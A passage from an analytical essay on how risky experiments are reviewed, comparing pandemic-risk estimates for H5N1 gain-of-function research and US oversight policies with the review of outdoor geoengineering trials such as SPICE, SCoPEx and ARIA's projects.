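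One estimate of pandemic risk started with infections reported by American laboratories that handle dangerous agents. At biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, these laboratories had reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. In published models, a worker infected with a transmissible flu had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

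For the number of deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's seven billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. (The article gives the smallest pandemic as two million deaths, but its inputs multiply to about 17 million, and the figure of 2,000 needs the larger number.)

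Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They acknowledged that it might be too high, because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because they divided infections at level 3 by laboratory-years at several levels, and because other countries might have weaker safety standards.

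Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that averages for American laboratories did not account for the precautions in his own. His staff handled the virus through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets and worked in pairs with animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1, took antiviral drugs after any incident, and had to go into quarantine after a possible exposure. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015), in the same issue of the journal, disputed nearly every step of his argument.

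Fouchier started from the same infection reports and the same 5 to 60 percent chance of spread. For a laboratory with ten workers, his adjustments compare with the original calculation as follows.

| Input | Fouchier's reduction in the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of infection before special precautions | About 14-fold | The record is too short to show that viral infections are that rare |
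| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10-fold | An arbitrary number, and no help if the virus leaves the building |
| Vaccination | 3-fold | The record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs | 5-fold | Also partly counted already, and the drugs may not work on a new strain |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100-fold | More like 5- to 8-fold, if somebody notices in time |
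| Quarantine | 100-fold | An arbitrary number that also depends on noticing |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | Contradicts the original reason for the experiments |
| Combined | About 40 million-fold | |

The first row comes from how Fouchier counted infections. None of the four reported infections involved a virus, so he put the number of viral infections at less than one for the whole record. He divided that by the number of people with access to the laboratories, rather than the number of laboratories, and then multiplied the result by ten, the number of his workers.

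The same statistical problem had weakened the RHIC panel's use of the Moon. Seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to three in 2,044, or 0.15 percent. This is not far below the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. They added that viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

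Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his precautions together as if they failed independently, but several of them fail at the same time if nobody notices an exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in which staff moved dangerous material that they mistakenly believed was safe out of a high-containment laboratory. Workers at the receiving laboratory would have had no reason to take antivirals or go into quarantine.

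Fouchier's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that infected workers are noticed. If one infection in ten at his laboratory went unnoticed, antivirals, reduced shedding and quarantine would make no difference in those cases. By a rough calculation that leaves his other inputs unchanged, the upper end of his estimate would then rise about 5,000-fold, from once in 33 billion years to once in about seven million. That is still a small probability, but if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, it would mean about 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the original estimate may well be too high for a laboratory as careful as the one in Rotterdam.

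### If ferrets are not people

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. He considered a death rate of 60 percent unrealistic because he believed doctors miss mild cases of H5N1. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that other researchers had refuted the main evidence for large numbers of missed cases, though they did not regard the question as settled.

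In 2011 Fouchier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he later stressed that it spread less readily than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, an NSABB member, complained in 2012 that the original paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal too. The board had relied heavily on Fouchier's account of his own work, and it received his revised account between its two votes.

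If results in ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful. Supporters had argued that the work would help health officials recognize threatening strains in nature, and CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because of such findings. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only one in four of the ferret-adapted strains would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But officials using the results to choose which natural strains to worry about would be wrong three times out of four.

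Fouchier had already answered part of this, writing that ferret experiments can teach scientists how flu spreads in general, even if nobody can apply a particular result directly to humans. This is a fair defence of the work as basic science, but a weaker reason to accept a pandemic risk, because safer experiments can also produce basic knowledge. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought reviewers should compare the benefits with what the same money could achieve elsewhere in flu research, rather than with doing nothing.

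Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Fouchier declared funding from NIH and the European Union for this kind of research, and a patent on a related technique. Lipsitch and Inglesby had campaigned for the pause, and they left it to "impartial risk assessors" to adjust for Fouchier's precautions.

### The Gryphon analysis

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, as that impartial assessor. The NSABB first drew up a framework for the study and approved it unanimously in May 2015 (NSABB, 2015). NIH then used the framework to supervise Gryphon. NIH called the assessment independent, and Gryphon did not do the experiments itself. But NIH, the main funder of the research, selected the assessor and supervised its work, which falls short of what Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for.

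Gryphon's study took eight months. According to *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation by the firm's principal investigator (Casagrande, 2016), the study had three main parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. Gryphon compared modified strains with natural ones to find out how much risk the modifications added to work that laboratories were already doing.

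For accidents, the team assigned a probability to each step in chains of events that might lead from a spill or a needlestick to an outbreak. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) reported in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that human error dominated the risk. In one scenario, the chance that a person would respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. Errors after an exposure, such as not reporting it, could also make the consequences much worse. These findings support Lipsitch and Inglesby's doubts about precautions that depend on people noticing a problem and responding correctly.

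The data on laboratory errors and accidents were poor. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of human error rates measured directly in a biological setting, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents or near misses, and no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

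NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Gryphon could give only relative risks, which show whether one experiment is more dangerous than another but not whether either is safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande regretted that this left open what level of risk was acceptable and distracted from the policy debate. The collider physicists had also lacked an agreed threshold, but they had published limits on the absolute risk.

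Others took absolute numbers from the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. This range covers the whole country, so it is hard to compare with figures for a single laboratory. Even so, its lower end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for Rotterdam, and its upper end matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for one average laboratory. The range deserves little confidence, given what Gryphon's own staff wrote about the missing data, but it suggests that a third party using more detailed methods found a far higher risk than Fouchier had.

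Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. Klotz (2015), a fellow at an arms control organization, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages before the NSABB met in January 2016. He commented only on the chapter on accidents.

In its final recommendations of May 2016, the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra review. Persuaded by Gryphon and others, it also recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier but had warned only its own pilots. The White House's January 2017 guidance left out the database.

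### A panel that hardly met

That guidance became the basis of the P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") framework. HHS adopted it in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted a little over three years. From then on, an NIH institute considering a project for funding had to decide whether the project might create or use a pathogen made more capable of causing a pandemic. If so, the institute sent the proposal to an HHS panel, which advised on whether to fund it, but the funder still made the decision.

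Experts from outside the funding agency could now assess an experiment before it began, which the NSABB had been unable to do in 2011. But the panel reviewed only the projects that the funder sent it. By 2020 it had completed just two reviews, of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 projects, both carried over from before 2017. A third review followed.

Perhaps very few projects met the definition. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of federal oversight, said instead that NIH was nullifying the policy by not flagging projects. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because NIH published nothing about the projects it had decided not to refer.

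HHS did not disclose who sat on the panel or publish its reasoning. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out in a 2020 editorial that both reviews had taken place behind closed doors, although the White House had encouraged transparency. HHS had some reason for caution, since proposals contain unpublished ideas and a detailed account of the dangers could be an information hazard, but that is a poor reason to hide the members' names. Brookhaven had named its physicist reviewers and Cambridge its citizen reviewers, so anyone could look into their interests. With P3CO, the public had to trust that the members were competent and free of conflicts, and that they had a convincing answer to the objections people had been making since 2011.

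The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticized the arrangements, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that opposes much of this research, but its account of the audit fits the lack of public records.

### New advice and a new policy

The Covid-19 pandemic made the issue far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2022 HHS reconvened the NSABB and held public meetings. In early 2023 the board recommended widening the definition of work that needed review, dropping blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development, and making the process more open. It still saw value in the research, and U.S. Right to Know quotes it as writing that new technological capabilities create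 "a moral obligation" to explore what they make possible.

The White House then consulted on how to change the rules. Twenty-seven people, including Lipsitch, signed *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023). People who had criticized the government's approach since 2014 could therefore make their case to those writing the next version.

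A new policy in May 2024 combined the rules on misuse with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers first had to identify risky work themselves, and their institutions had to check their judgment before the funder saw the proposal. The most dangerous category also needed a review at department level. The policy spread responsibility more widely than P3CO had, but it relied more on people who wanted the grant.

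At a Senate hearing that July, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the American system as imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. She said each policy had taken many experts years to develop, though each was also a reaction to the threat that seemed most pressing at the time.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", suspend projects that might fit this description, and replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Agencies suspended projects quickly but took more than 14 months to replace the policy.

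*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubt that these projects belong in the same category as work on an airborne bird flu.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules. Under P3CO, a panel could recommend going ahead with a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it. The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban covers mirror organisms and the re-creation of extinct pathogens.

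If a project might have one of these outcomes, it has to go to a single "independent third-party review body", which checks that the work does not fall under the ban. The policy corrects several weaknesses of P3CO:

- The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
- Every year it must publish a report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive information.
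- It can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not risky.
- Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The audits are the most useful of these changes, because they let reviewers look for projects that nobody has flagged. Calling the body "independent" is harder to justify, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it. Its "final recommendation" still goes to the funding agency, which makes the decision. Researchers still make the first judgment about their own work.

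The policy sets a rough threshold for likelihood but doesn't consider the size of the disaster. Research has the "potential" for one of the seven outcomes if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is possible but "highly unlikely" doesn't count. Experts could reasonably call a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a pandemic strain highly unlikely, and the experiment would then not need to go to the review body. The threshold could therefore exclude the improbable disasters that Kent and Ord wanted reviewers to take seriously, although it would be a sensible way to save effort for most hazards.

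ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, promises "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree that the policy provides one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause complications. Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. One cause of the uncertainty is that the main text presents the ban as absolute, but a footnote says reviewers should weigh the possible benefits for new medicines against the harm.

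Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Critics of a ban can reasonably point to medicines that would not be developed, but under P3CO the government never published an analysis that would let anyone compare those losses with the risk.

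The rules apply mainly to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must also report risky work paid for by others, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. Purely computational research, including designing new biological agents, remains legal and eligible for federal funding unless it involves certain foreign countries or organizations. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a general biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

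The funding agencies were supposed to set up the review body by 18 October 2026, but there seems to have been no public announcement of it. The suspensions of 2025 stay in force until the body exists and the agencies have issued their detailed guidance.

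## How have outdoor geoengineering experiments been reviewed?

Most outdoor geoengineering trials are too small to do physical harm, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory could start a pandemic by itself. Harvard researchers, for example, planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. Cooling the planet noticeably would take about a million tonnes of particles a year, at least 500 million times as much.

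The feared catastrophe would come from the large-scale use that a trial might lead to. Spraying particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, could shift rainfall across whole regions. If the spraying suddenly stopped after the world had come to depend on it, the warming it had masked would return within years, which researchers call termination shock. Critics also worry that governments may cut emissions more slowly if they expect a technical fix, a problem known as moral hazard.

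The risk of a trial therefore has two parts:

risk of a trial = direct harm + (change in the chance of deployment × harm from deployment)

The direct physical risk from an outdoor trial is usually close to zero. The trial's effect on the risk from later deployment depends more on politics than physics, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. A trial could even lower that risk by showing that a technique doesn't work. Reviewers have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether they should consider this effect.

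### LOHAFEX: an assessment with the ship at sea

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron to seawater so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Some of the carbon may sink when the algae die. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* was heading for the Southern Ocean with 20 tonnes of iron sulphate for an Indo-German trial called LOHAFEX. The scientists planned to spread it over 300 square kilometres, at about 0.07 grams per square metre.

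Campaigners said the ocean fertilization trial broke a moratorium that governments had agreed in Bonn the year before, which exempted only small studies in coastal waters. The Alfred Wegener Institute, which operated the ship, denied this, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment draws fire*. The German science ministry then suspended the trial. *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (Schiermeier, 2009) reports that the ministry told the institute to commission an independent assessment of environmental safety, which would have let the institute choose its own assessors.

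Within two weeks, the Alfred Wegener Institute announced in *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted* (2009) that scientific and legal reviews had found no breach of environmental standards or international law. It said the research and environment ministries had sought these reviews, so the ministries may have taken over the choice of reviewers.

The German Federal Environment Ministry was still unhappy. In *Federal Environment Ministry regrets approval by Federal Research Ministry*, it disputed that LOHAFEX was only basic research. It pointed to a magazine interview in which the project's head predicted that objections to iron fertilisation would be "swept aside" once people felt helpless about climate change. The reviews had covered the trial's effects and legality, but the ministry was worried about its purpose.

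The team reported in March that the algae had fixed little carbon dioxide. The German science news service idw (2009) said this had dampened hopes for the method in the Southern Ocean.

### The London Protocol framework

The London Protocol is an international treaty on dumping at sea. In October 2008, three months before LOHAFEX, its members and those of the older London Convention agreed that governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding what qualifies, which works in four steps:

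1. **Initial assessment.** The proposal has to add to scientific knowledge, explain why other methods won't do, and go through peer review. The researchers must commit to publishing their results. Economic interests must not influence the design, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment.
2. **Environmental assessment.** The researchers describe the site, estimate what marine life would be exposed to and how it would respond, and plan how to limit the risk.
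3. **Decision.** The government grants permission only if the conditions keep environmental harm as low as practicable and make the most of the scientific benefit.
4. **Monitoring.** The researchers measure what happens, and governments use the findings in later decisions.

The framework covers experiments of any size, though small ones require less paperwork. Its rule about profit extends the assessment to the researchers' motives, which a pure safety assessment would miss, but most of the assessment concerns the effects of the trial itself. The framework is not binding.

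In 2012 a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia, without going through any such assessment. Its backers hoped to sell carbon credits. Oksanen notes in *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) that one of the islands' two Haida band councils had approved the project, though many Haida people rejected it. The treaty's members responded in 2013 with an amendment that would make similar rules binding and allow them to cover other kinds of marine geoengineering. Ten years later only a handful of countries had ratified it, far short of the two-thirds of members needed for it to take effect.

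### SPICE and its stage gate

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British university project with funding from three public research councils. Its engineers wanted to fly a tethered balloon one kilometre up and spray out water, which could not have affected the climate. They wanted to learn how the tether and hose behaved, with a view to building a 20-kilometre version that could deliver particles to the stratosphere.

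The research councils made the flight subject to a stage gate, a point at which a project must satisfy set criteria before it may take its next step. The containment levels for recombinant DNA were also a form of staged permission, but they concerned only barriers. The SPICE team had to satisfy a panel on five criteria:

- The team had identified the risks of the test, could manage them, and had shown that they were acceptable.
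- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had explained clearly what the project was and what it was for.
- The team had described possible later applications and their effects, and had a way to keep these under review.
- The team had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

Because of the last two criteria, the review of a harmless water spray also covered the consequences of deployment. Slides on the National Academies website list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member from civil society. The panel advised the research councils on whether the test should proceed and on what conditions, according to Fondazione Bassetti's (2013) summary of a paper on the method.

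When the panel met in June 2011, it found that the team had largely dealt with safety and regulation but had more to do on the other three criteria. The councils postponed the flight in September, when campaigners were already lobbying to have it scrapped. Meanwhile, researchers ran public workshops about the test. Almost all participants were willing to let it go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere.

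In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, canceled the flight. He cited the lack of any rules for such experiments and a patent application for a similar delivery system, which two people involved in the project had filed before it began. Watson said the team learned about the application only a year into the work.

REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly* claims that applying the framework behind the five criteria led to the trial's withdrawal. British universities write these case studies to show that their research had an impact, so they have a strong incentive to overstate the framework's effect. The review did delay the flight, which may have given the patent time to become a problem. But none of the five criteria directly covered whether anyone on the team stood to make money, which the London Protocol framework had covered a year earlier.

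### SCoPEx and the committee that never gave a verdict

In Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to release two kilograms of dust from a balloon whose gondola had propellers. They planned to observe how the plume mixed and spread, and compare the results with computer simulations.

Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019, several years into the project. According to DSG, a nonprofit whose founder was on the committee, Harvard wanted advice on the quality and importance of the science, the risks, how well the team was managing them, and whether and how to involve the public. The committee advised the university's vice provost for research and the scientists, and had no power to stop anything. Its members knew they were not very representative. *Membership Update*, a notice about two new appointments, also invited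 applications from people in low- and middle-income countries.

Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it "started with a blank piece of paper". Its members settled on four reviews, covering the project's finances, its scientific merit, the law and engagement with society. SilverLining, a nonprofit that promotes geoengineering research, thought this was the wrong emphasis. Its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* argued that climate change made the science urgent and that the process should do more to support it.

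The team planned a first flight for June 2021 to test steering, power and communications. It would launch from Esrange, a site near Kiruna in northern Sweden run by the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. The company's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) correctly stressed that no material would enter the atmosphere. Campaigners replied, also correctly, in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight* that the equipment test was meant to prepare for a later release.

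Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, whom nobody from the project had consulted. Oksanen reports that the Saami Council first heard of the flight in February 2021, from campaigners who opposed geoengineering. Later that month, the Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to demand cancellation. According to the Council's summary of the letter, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they objected because the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences" and because neither the Saami nor Swedish society had been asked.

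The full letter, as Oksanen describes it, also raised termination shock and moral hazard, and complained that almost everyone on the committee was a US citizen or resident. It objected most sharply to a passage in the draft public engagement plan, which said that no research project should have to address questions about moral hazard or about who would govern deployment. The Saami Council replied that SCoPEx could not be treated like other research because the technology's risks were extraordinary. It wanted no such experiments until there was full global consensus that they were acceptable.

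On 31 March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation, which owned the launch site, cancelled the flight before the review committee had decided whether to recommend it. The company noted that scientists were divided over geoengineering. According to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the committee had separately recommended waiting until there had been engagement in Sweden, which it expected to delay the flight until 2022. The Harvard Crimson quotes the committee's promise of a "listening-based engagement activity" with Swedish and Indigenous people.

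The listening exercise never took place. The Saami Council later organised a letter, signed by more than 30 Indigenous organisations, asking Harvard to abandon the whole project. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock called the committee's work "a valuable model" in *An Update on SCoPEx*. In its final advice, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) asked Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any future launch, and to engage people near the site first.

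Bedsworth is more critical of the process. She writes that because the committee arrived late, it could not influence early choices about the project, and some outsiders accused it of existing to justify the experiment. The committee and the scientists also struggled over which of them should run the public engagement. She worries most about a remark by one of the lead scientists, who said after the Swedish cancellation that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

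### Alameda finds out from the news

Marine cloud brightening means spraying fine sea salt into low clouds so they reflect more sunlight. In spring 2024, University of Washington researchers ran a salt sprayer for a total of about 20 minutes on the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were working with SilverLining, which The Maritime Executive's *City of Alameda Halts Climate Tech Experiment Aboard a WWII Carrier* (2024) names as the funder.

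The museum had agreed to the experiment, but the city, which leases the museum its site, learned of it from the press. City officials ordered a halt in May for breach of the lease and hired consultants to study the spray. The consultants found that it would not harm the environment, sensitive species or people nearby. The council still voted unanimously on 5 June to end the experiment, as Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports.

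At the hearing, the programme's director, Sarah Doherty, apologised for relying on the museum to deal with the city. "We now know that that was an error," she said, according to *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (2024). Bedsworth considers the trial well designed and responsible, but she respects the council's decision and attributes it partly to the lack of open engagement. The safety studies supported the researchers, but by then safety was no longer the only issue.

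### Britain's ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research in Britain, runs the Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which has £56.8 million for 22 projects. Watson, who cancelled the SPICE flight, now leads one of them, which flies drones through volcanic eruptions. Jack Stilgoe, who helped develop the framework behind the SPICE criteria, sits on the programme's oversight committee.

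Five of the projects involve outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out the steps each must pass:

- The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release toxic materials.
- The team has to talk to local communities before fixing a site. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.
- An independent environmental and legal assessment goes to the community, which can ask for changes.
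- The oversight committee examines the scientific value, the risks, the engagement and the wider effects on society, then makes a recommendation.
- ARIA's chief executive decides. He publishes the committee's letter with his reply, and must explain any disagreement.

Members of the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee may criticise the decision in public. ARIA invited them to serve, according to the committee's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators*, so it chose the people who judge its projects. But anyone can look up the members' names and advice, which was impossible with the American panel on dangerous pathogens.

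The first case was a University of Cambridge project to thicken Arctic sea ice. In winter, the researchers pump seawater onto the ice, where it freezes, hoping the ice will last longer in summer. The sites are near Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, two mostly Inuit communities in northern Canada.

In December 2025 the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approving the trial, provided that ARIA confirmed it was legal and work with the communities continued. The committee accepted that the trial was small and resembled earlier ones that local bodies had approved. But it quoted the mission statements of the organisations involved, one of which aims to "prove and scale" ways of preserving the ice. Because large-scale use could affect Inuit far from the test sites, the committee told ARIA to make its best effort to also get consent from two larger Inuit organisations,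 one Canadian and one international. It suggested that ARIA consider postponing the trial if they had not consented by the start.

Nine days later the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) he accepted that the two communities had consented. He told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the larger organisations before the experiments began and to build consent with them over time. He did not take up the idea of postponing the experiments, which were due to start in January, so only a few weeks over Christmas and New Year were left for the consultation. Gur's decision is defensible for a trial of this size, but it shows that a decision-maker can weaken an adviser's strongest suggestion. The public can see this only because ARIA publishes both letters.

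A Canadian law firm later confirmed that the project had all its permits for the 2026 season. People in Cambridge Bay largely support the project, according to The Narwhal. A team member told Mongabay that the team treated about a quarter of a one-square-kilometre site there, and that by the end of May the treated ice was 50 centimetres thicker than untreated ice (*In the Canadian Arctic, an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice*, 2026).

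This was a fairly easy first case, because the researchers were adding frozen seawater to sea ice in places where they already had local support. The second outdoor project, on cloud brightening over Australia's Great Barrier Reef, also builds on existing relationships. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reports that the other three were still looking for sites in April 2026 and that none had a confirmed location in Britain. A proposal that meets local opposition will be a much better test of ARIA's system.

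### Private money

ARIA's rules bind only the teams it funds. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide without outside review, selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. It launched some of the first in Mexico, which announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. A growing number of US states are also moving to ban solar geoengineering.

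Far more money has gone to Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that it has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. That is about the same as the budget of ARIA's whole programme at recent exchange rates, and investors will recoup it only if someone deploys the technology. Stardust may do careful science, but it has a much larger financial interest of the kind that stopped the SPICE experiment.

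Other private funders are trying to organise the field. In September 2026 the nonprofit Reflective published a plan of 45 research activities meant to establish whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could ever be responsible (Gruener, 2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*). The next month more than 250 people met in Reykjavik at a summit arranged by the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the attendees as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. The meeting was closed to the public, an awkward choice given that the field's best-known trials collapsed because people felt left out.

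One proposed remedy is a shared system of research governance that any funder could adopt. CEEW, an Indian think tank whose founder sits on ARIA's committee, announced that ARIA would work towards being the first institution to join. Membership would be voluntary, so the companies that most need outside review could choose not to join.

### Did review fail when it stopped harmless trials?

Supporters of the research have a reasonable complaint, because the SPICE water spray, the Kiruna flight and the Alameda salt spray posed no serious physical danger, and all three ended before the scientists learned what they wanted to know. The teams that were stopped had also told people what they were doing, or at least had not hidden it, while the Haida Gwaii venture and Make Sunsets skipped review and carried out their releases. If this pattern continues, researchers will learn to keep quiet, as the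 SCoPEx scientist's remark suggests.

But review can't fairly be blamed for all of this. The SPICE panel had asked for more work, and the project's leader cancelled the flight. The SCoPEx committee never reached a verdict. The only formal review in Alameda cleared the experiment. Researchers lost the Kiruna and Alameda sites because people with control over the site, or a claim to the land, learned of the plans late and from someone other than the researchers. An earlier and broader review might have saved both trials.

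Some experiments have gone ahead after researchers asked for local consent. Oksanen contrasts Kiruna with an earlier cloud-brightening trial at the Great Barrier Reef, where the researchers sought the agreement of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer. That trial went ahead, and so did the one in Cambridge Bay. No amount of consultation or review would satisfy some opponents. In Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, campaigners call the risks of solar geoengineering "fundamental" and say engagement cannot resolve them. Many of the people who live near a test site are more open to persuasion.

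Whether reviewers should consider deployment is a harder question. The only reason to test a stratospheric hose is that someone might later want to use one, so it would be artificial to judge the test only as an exercise in spraying water. Reviewers can usefully ask who would own the technology, who would profit, and whether the results will be public, because the answers affect how likely a trial is to create pressure for deployment. ARIA, for instance, requires its teams to publish all their experimental data and license their patents for free for research.

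The Saami Council's demand for full global consensus goes much further. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use these techniques or on what terms, so in practice the demand would prohibit outdoor research indefinitely. Someone who thinks that trials nearly always bring deployment closer could accept such a ban, but LOHAFEX is evidence against that view, since its disappointing results gave governments less reason to fertilise the Southern Ocean.

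## Who should appoint, pay and empower a review panel?

Reviewers can depend on the people they review in four ways:

- **Money:** their salary or grants come from the laboratory or its funder.
- **Career:** they want to use the results themselves, or to stay welcome in the field.
- **Appointment:** the people who want the experiment choose the reviewers and set their question.
- **Information:** they see only what the experimenters show them.

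| Panel | Money | Career | Appointment | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | The Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, helped fund all four members | All four had an interest in the collider's results | The laboratory's director | Mostly published physics |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN employed four of the five | Same four worked in its theory division | CERN's management | Mostly published physics |
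| Asilomar, 1975 | Some would need grants for such work | Nearly all worked in or near the field | Berg, who had planned such an experiment | Little data existed |
| Cambridge board, 1976 | No income from the research | None did biological research | The city manager | Relied on witnesses and the universities |
| US biosecurity board (NSABB), 2012 | Some worked in fields that NIH funds | None belonged to either bird flu team | The government, which had funded both studies | Relied heavily on Fouchier's account |
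| US pathogen panel (P3CO), from 2017 | Unknown, as the names were secret | Unknown | The health department, NIH's parent | Only projects that NIH referred |
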